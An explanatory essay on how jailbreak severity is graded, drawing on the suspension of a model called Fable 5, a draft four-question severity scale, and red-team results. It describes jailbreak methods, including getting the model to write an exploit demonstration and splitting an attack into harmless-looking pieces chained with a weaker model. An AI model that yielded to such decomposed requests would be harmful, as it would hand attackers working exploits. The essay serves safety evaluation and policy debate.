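Fable 5's suspension shows how much can depend on grading a single jailbreak. According to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality,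 so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. It classed the jailbreak as minor because the technique unlocked only behaviour that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

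The bounty result and the Amazon report don't contradict each other, because a narrow jailbreak is not a universal one. Still, the bounty result didn't prevent a suspension of more than two weeks. If Anthropic's assessment was right, an agreed scale might have shortened the suspension. But the government may have had other reasons, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the jailbreak minor.

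Anthropic has since published a draft of such a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

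The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other answers. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

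The scale separates expertise in hacking from expertise in manipulating language models, which many attacker tiers combine. But the answer to the question about existing tools depends on who chooses the tools for comparison, so a developer who wants a low score has a reason to search hard for a weaker model that can do the same thing.

Disputes about severity will probably be common. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product.

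Anthropic's later tests of Fable 5.1 show how much these judgements can matter. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to help with cyberattacks. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, and four of these led to a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic did not count these as failures of Fable 5.1, partly because the weaker model supplied the critical steps. A company worried about real attacks might count all four, since an attacker can easily use two models.

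Expert testing has also changed safeguards before a launch, as when OpenAI patched the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6. None of FAR.AI's fixed variants was a universal jailbreak for the same model, and most of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had similarly reassuring early results. These results covered only fixed attacks, so they would have misled a reader who took them as a reason to deploy against skilled attackers.

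There appears to be no published case of a buyer changing a purchase because of a tiered result, and no study comparing decisions made with tiered reports to those made with a single worst-case figure. The closest work, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compared how transparent and verifiable system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but did not test whether reading them improved anyone's decisions. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving half of a group of security buyers tiered reports on a set of systems and the other half single figures for the same systems, then comparing their choices with how the systems held up against attackers the reports had not covered.
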